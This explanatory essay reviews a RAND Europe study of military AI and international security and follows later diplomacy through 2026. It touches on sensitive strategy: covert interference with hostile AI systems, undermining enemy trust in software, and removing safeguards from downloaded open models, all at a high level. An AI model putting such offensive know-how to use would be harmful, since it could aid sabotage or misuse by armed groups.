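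The first country to use a new technology often does not benefit most from it, because others learn from its mistakes or find countermeasures. General-purpose technology spreads especially easily. Russian and Ukrainian forces, for example, have copied each other's tactics with commercial drones. Black and colleagues expected secret, purpose-built military software to give a longer-lasting advantage, since outsiders cannot easily see how it works.

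The Arena ratings support the argument for general-purpose models, as Chinese developers made up most of a 300-point gap in less than three years. But a given delay matters more when progress is faster. If some measure of AI capability doubles every twelve months, a country nine months behind has about 59% of the leader's capability (2^(−9/12)). If capability doubles every four months, the same delay leaves it with about 21% (2^(−9/4)). The leader might also use its better AI to speed up its own research and lengthen the delay, and catching up later would do little for a state that had already lost a war.

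### Whether ethical limits are a handicap

Black and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt Western officials' frequent complaint that they are at a disadvantage because authoritarian rivals accept fewer limits on military AI. Rivals may not use AI very differently in practice. Even if they do, they can lose political support at home and abroad by using it carelessly. Opponents can also counter such systems by other means, for instance by attacking the sensors and communications they rely on.

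In *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, written for the Royal Air Force's *Air & Space Power 2025*, Black (2025) called the choice between ethics and advantage a "false dichotomy". He argued that commanders will only make full use of systems they trust, and that allies work together more easily if they share standards. He also thought that democracies have a duty to adopt AI quickly, so that less scrupulous states do not gain the lead and force everyone into a race to lower standards.

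Black warned against demanding perfect explanations from software. He pointed out that air forces already send large numbers of people to war even though their minds are a "black box", and prepare them through training, doctrine and leadership. The comparison is fair up to a point, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas pilots will make different ones, which is a reason to test a model more thoroughly than any single pilot.

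Black's case is strongest where ethics and effectiveness require the same thing, such as testing a system for hidden failures or protecting it from sabotage, and weaker where they conflict. He accepts that greater autonomy may be militarily necessary when threats arrive too fast for people to respond or when jamming cuts communications. A state that insists on human approval in those conditions may lose some effectiveness, and he gives no evidence of how much.

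*Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* (2025), an article in The Conversation, makes a case for restraint that, unlike Black's, still holds if restraint brings a military disadvantage. The British government's 2025 defence review predicted that competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards. The article accepts that this may be true but argues that it does not justify lower British standards, because ethics is partly about "who we are".

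### Companies and armed groups

AI also gives power to non-state organisations. Defence ministries buy too little AI to shape its market as they shape the market for warships, so they often have to accept what companies offer. Companies can also influence the rules for their own products. The Belfer Center points to the US Army's new Detachment 201, which gave posts to senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. But some technology workers object to military work, which Black and colleagues thought could put democracies at a disadvantage against states that can compel cooperation.

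Armed groups have gained most visibly from cheap drones. The Houthis in Yemen have used Iranian drones against Saudi Arabia and in the Red Sea, where their opponents must protect expensive ships from much cheaper weapons. A state that supplies AI-enabled systems to an armed group can deny responsibility for the group's attacks and, if it controls the software, may also gain more control over the group.

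Biological weapons are the worst case. Black and colleagues (2024) wrote that early evidence suggested people were overstating the danger from the language models of the time. One of their sources was a RAND experiment in which Mouton and colleagues (2024) found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams wrote with a language model and plans they wrote with the internet alone.

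That finding is no longer a good guide, because models have improved so much. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one model. The public gets the one with strong biology safeguards, while biomedical and cybersecurity organisations must apply for the other.

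These precautions show that a leading developer takes the danger seriously, but not how much a model would help an attacker, who would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They also protect only models that companies control access to. Anyone can download an open model and try to remove its safeguards, and the best open models are now only months behind the leading models. The narrow gap between American and Chinese AI looks reassuring to people who fear a single dominant power, but it also shortens the time before armed groups can get dangerous capabilities.

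### The race towards general AI

The study's description of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "largely theoretical" became outdated sooner than most of its judgements. In a November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. AGI has not arrived, but governments now have reason to plan for it to arrive within a few years.

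RAND's own work has changed accordingly. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned jointly with RAND, starts from the premise that humanity is approaching the ability to build AGI. Its contributors disagree about whether the race itself is more dangerous than the uncertain period before anyone succeeds. They also disagree about whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

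The 2024 study treated AGI mainly as a safety problem. In a 2026 chapter, Black adds the danger that an escalating race to build advanced AI or AGI could bring states into conflict. He recommends combining military and economic pressure with diplomacy to manage the competition, and he still wants armed forces to adopt AI responsibly.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to focus on avoiding disaster during the race to AGI, whoever is ahead. It recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win or slow the race. This strategy would suit a government that does not know how soon AGI will arrive. It would help less if the first state to build AGI gained an advantage that resilience could not offset.

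Middle powers have less say over the pace of this race but would still be affected by its results. CFG's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, which Black reviewed before publication, calls on the president of the European Commission to order a report on preparing for AGI. It suggests modelling this on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, which had enough political weight to get governments' attention.

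## What the study told governments to do, and what has happened since

Black and colleagues wrote their recommendations mainly for Britain, though most would suit any middle power. They wanted the government to make better use of AI itself, make military AI harder for hostile states and armed groups to use, and help write the international rules. Eight priority actions serve these aims:

| Aim | Priority actions |
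|---|---|
| Benefit more from AI | Invest in AI and adopt it faster across defence, while preparing the country for accidents and hostile use |
| Restrict hostile users | Run a coordinated campaign to restrict or slow their use of military AI, or make it more expensive |
| Shape international rules | Lead efforts to understand the risks and share the findings; agree confidence-building measures with partners and competitors; build broad support for norms of responsible behaviour; set up small-group talks on nuclear and biological risks; use AI to check compliance with agreements, and find ways to check agreements about AI; gradually merge the many separate initiatives |

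Three-quarters of the actions involve diplomacy, but the first two actions are whole programmes of work, so diplomacy should not necessarily take up three-quarters of a government's effort.

### Faster adoption at home

Britain had published a series of AI plans by 2024. Black and colleagues looked at what tends to hold such plans back, but did not assess the plans themselves. They advised the ministry to field systems that do 60–80% of the job and then improve them with feedback from users, instead of specifying everything in advance. Earlier attempts to buy equipment this way had failed because of short-term thinking, turf wars, too little money and a lack of senior officials who took responsibility. Some of the experts also thought that armed forces in peacetime were too reluctant to give up old equipment and programmes to make room for AI.

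The advice to start with an unfinished system suits ordering spare parts, where errors waste money, better than targeting, where they may kill the wrong people. Black and colleagues call for testing and certification elsewhere in the study, but they don't say for which uses a 60–80% solution would be unacceptable.

The same action includes making the country more resilient to malfunctions and to enemies using AI to influence elections or disrupt financial markets. Black and colleagues thought this had received too little attention because no single department is responsible for it.

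### Making military AI harder for hostile users

AI is mostly software, but it depends on chips, electricity, data and skilled people, which governments can control more easily than code. The study's suggestions include export controls, better protection of training data, and monitoring energy use to find hidden computing facilities. The American chip rules are one example of this approach.

Black and colleagues also wanted governments to be able to interfere with hostile systems already in use, secretly in peacetime or openly in war. Another option was to weaken enemy commanders' trust in their software's output. They suggested competing with Chinese and Russian exports by offering other countries alternatives and helping them set up democratic oversight. These measures would give a government time to fix its own problems with adopting AI.

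RAND Europe recommended a "campaigning approach" because the tools for influencing military AI belong to many departments, allies and companies. It would begin with a careful comparison of each side's strengths and weaknesses, which might also correct exaggerated fears of falling behind.

### Lessons from earlier agreements

For the international rules, Black and colleagues looked at how governments had dealt with other dangerous technologies. American and Soviet talks on nuclear weapons achieved little in the 1950s, but the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty the following year. Later treaties limited the number, range and positioning of certain weapons. Each side could check the other's compliance, and both agreed not to interfere with these checks or with early-warning systems.

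The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 gave the American and Soviet navies rules for how to behave during encounters at sea and ways to report and defuse incidents. Black and colleagues describe it as a successful model that could inspire agreements in other areas. It is probably a better model for rules on how drones behave near a rival's forces than for limits on their software, which a ship's crew cannot observe.

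Biological weapons show how hard it is to check technology that also has peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons and includes confidence-building measures, but negotiations on a formal verification system failed. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger, and states have made more progress in destroying their stockpiles under it.

Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions tried to create a global norm by starting with the countries that were willing to sign. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, which limited the effect. The landmine ban still has broad formal support. In December 2025 the General Assembly backed it by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. But at the time, several members of the treaty were reportedly planning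 to leave.

### Why AI is harder to control

Software crosses borders easily, and private companies develop most AI for civilian customers, so a strict ban could deprive a country of much of AI's economic benefit. It is also hard to judge from a distance how capable a military system is or how closely people supervise it. Governments have decades of evidence about nuclear risks but little about AI, and they disagree about what the evidence means. Black and colleagues add that AI, unlike a missile, changes who or what does the thinking in a crisis.

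The difficulty of inspection matters more if states want to cheat. Black and colleagues quote a 2020 article by Horowitz and colleagues, which argued that states seeking rules for military AI face a coordination problem more than a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination problem, states mainly need to agree on a rule, because each is happy to follow it if the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would gain by breaking it.

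Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states get 3 each if both keep a rule and 1 each if both break it. If a state that breaks the rule alone gets only 2, it has no reason to cheat on a partner that keeps it, and a public promise may be enough. If it gets 4, it has a reason to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch it with probability d, after which the other state also drops the rule and the cheating state gets 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, on average, which is less than 3 only if d is more than a third.

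Inspection can therefore work without being perfect, which supports Black and colleagues' advice to research an incomplete verification system and improve it over time. But even a one-in-three chance of detection may be hard to achieve if an operator can change how a weapon behaves after the inspectors leave. For now, AI might be more useful for checking other agreements, such as limits on nuclear weapons, and success there could ease tensions generally.

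Because of these difficulties, Black and colleagues propose that governments start with dialogue and confidence-building measures, then develop voluntary norms, and leave most binding agreements for later. Voluntary rules are easier to agree on and give states a chance to find out what works. They also carry less risk that one country will obey a treaty while its rivals ignore it.

The study's suggested confidence-building measures include publishing military doctrine on AI, reporting accidents in a standard way and declaring a pause on adding AI to nuclear command and control. States could also signal how much autonomy an uncrewed craft has, and avoid jamming a rival's craft so that it can still contact a human operator.

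Black and colleagues did not expect any of this to happen quickly. Agreements in other fields had taken years or decades, and the researchers feared that serious progress on AI would come only after a disaster or a near miss, as it had with nuclear weapons.

### Weakening a rival while seeking its trust

Black and colleagues name China as a competitor with which to build confidence, but they also cite American and Dutch limits on its access to advanced chips as a way to hold back rivals. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably wonder whether an offer of talks was also meant to hold China back.

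RAND Europe describes a "delicate dance" between strength and compromise. It argues that governments need a position of strength to influence an adversary, but also need dialogue and compromise to keep cooperation on the biggest dangers from breaking down.

The reply is partly convincing. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated while each kept a large arsenal, and a country with nothing to offer or withhold has little influence. There is also no conflict where terrorists are concerned, because nobody proposes building trust with them and rival states may even cooperate against them.

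The argument is less convincing for secret interference with another state's AI. A government can offer to relax an open restriction, such as an export control, as part of a bargain, but it cannot easily offer to stop sabotage that it denies. A country that suspects sabotage may also stop trusting its own warning systems during a crisis.

The Cold War agreements reduced this problem by putting some systems off limits. Black and colleagues suggest that states could similarly promise not to target nuclear command and control with AI or uncrewed systems. For conventional forces, they suggest that states avoid jamming each other's uncrewed craft. States could still interfere in other ways, such as sabotaging software, which could also cause enough confusion to start a war. A government can combine strength with dialogue, but it has to decide which systems it will leave alone and tell its rivals.

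### Pledges on nuclear weapons

The most promising agreement since the study came from talks between the United States and China. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI, four months before the British ministries commissioned the study. On 16 November 2024, the two countries affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) noted.

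Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the text of a summit in Seoul. Just Security reported that China objected mainly to language on keeping people involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. China therefore accepted something close to this language in talks with one rival after refusing it in a much larger group. This supports the study's case for handling nuclear risks in small forums, although the exact wording may also have mattered.

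The US–China statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which could allow a person to make that decision on the basis of a machine's mistake. British and French policy is to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". This wording also covers AI that warns of an attack or advises a leader.

The pledge also does not provide for inspections. This may matter less than for other rules, since most leaders have their own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. But a state that fears losing its leadership in a first strike has more reason to cheat.

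Attempts to turn such pledges into a wider commitment have met resistance. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this.

Britain, France, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, even though it cited British, French and American statements in support of human control. The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, each opposed it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) by RSIS, a Singaporean institute. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals.

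The resolution keeps the subject on the UN's agenda. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) argues that it created an important platform for further talks. But the nuclear-armed states have shown little interest in discussing the issue with countries that want to abolish their weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control at their first review conference. Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

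### Less support for broad agreements

The study placed some hope in REAIM, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The summits produce voluntary texts, and support for them has fallen since 2024:

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
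| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the joint declaration at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states that have endorsed the text so far. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states among them.

The text contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and thorough testing. It leaves out recommendations by REAIM's own expert commission for a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use and for a permanent dialogue. RSIS blamed the fall in support partly on a delay to the summit and on worsening relations between the United States and Europe. The summit ended without any sign of whether there would be a fourth.

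In 2023 the United States also launched its own Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 52 countries had endorsed by March 2024. Black and colleagues noted that its principles were much like REAIM's, though its framing was implicitly more critical of China. The similar principles help explain why they wanted overlapping initiatives to merge eventually, but the different framing would make merging these two difficult.

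The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The United Nations reported that the 2025 resolution still passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States objected to any UN attempt to control AI but welcomed discussions with other countries outside the UN.

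The 2025 resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. They did not agree on any of these measures, but largely agreed that talks should continue. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States stayed away and Russia opposed all binding measures.

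In the summer of 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute set up a research centre with broader support, including money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. In October the institute announced a forum on military AI, as well as work on voluntary guidelines for companies and on misuse by armed groups. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) also mentions a September proposal for the United States and China to alert each other to AI safety problems that could threaten national security.

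Events so far partly support the sequence of steps the study recommended. Large powers will still fund research and make narrow promises, even while they reject broader rules. But Black and colleagues expected voluntary agreements to build momentum, and fewer countries backed the third REAIM text than the first. Their call for patience makes the approach hard to disprove, since a treaty could still follow a few bad years. It also gives governments little help in deciding when to try something else.

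### British policy and the study's influence

Britain has moved in the direction the study recommended on adoption, at least in its stated plans. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee found that the Ministry of Defence's ambitions for AI exceeded what it had done. The government's Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, called for at least 10% of the equipment budget to go to novel technologies each year, and for a "digital targeting web" linking sensors and weapons by 2027.

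RAND researchers had described some of the obstacles in written evidence to the committee's inquiry. Jouan and colleagues pointed out that the ministry's equipment plan for 2022–2032 did not mention AI by name, although many of its programmes relied on it. The ministry also tended to fix technical requirements before buying began. Its AI experts worked mainly in specialist bodies, while officials in the armed forces' commands decided what each programme needed. A spending target alone would not solve these problems.

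The similarities between the study and later policy are weak evidence that the study influenced policy. Britain's Defence AI Strategy had already called for rapid adoption in 2022, and the government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Black and colleagues built on both. The government has published their study, but there is no public evidence that it led to the defence review's proposals or to Britain's positions at REAIM and the UN.

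Black and colleagues suggested a good deal of follow-on research, though they did not promise to do it. They wanted expert workshops to refine the framework, and a comparison of countries' defence AI to replace the general AI indices they had used. They also suggested "pre-mortems", in which, before a government adopts a policy, a team imagines that it has failed and works out why. RAND's web page for the project lists no later publication for the two ministries, which may have continued the work in private. The public therefore has the eight actions but no assessment of which would reduce the risks most.
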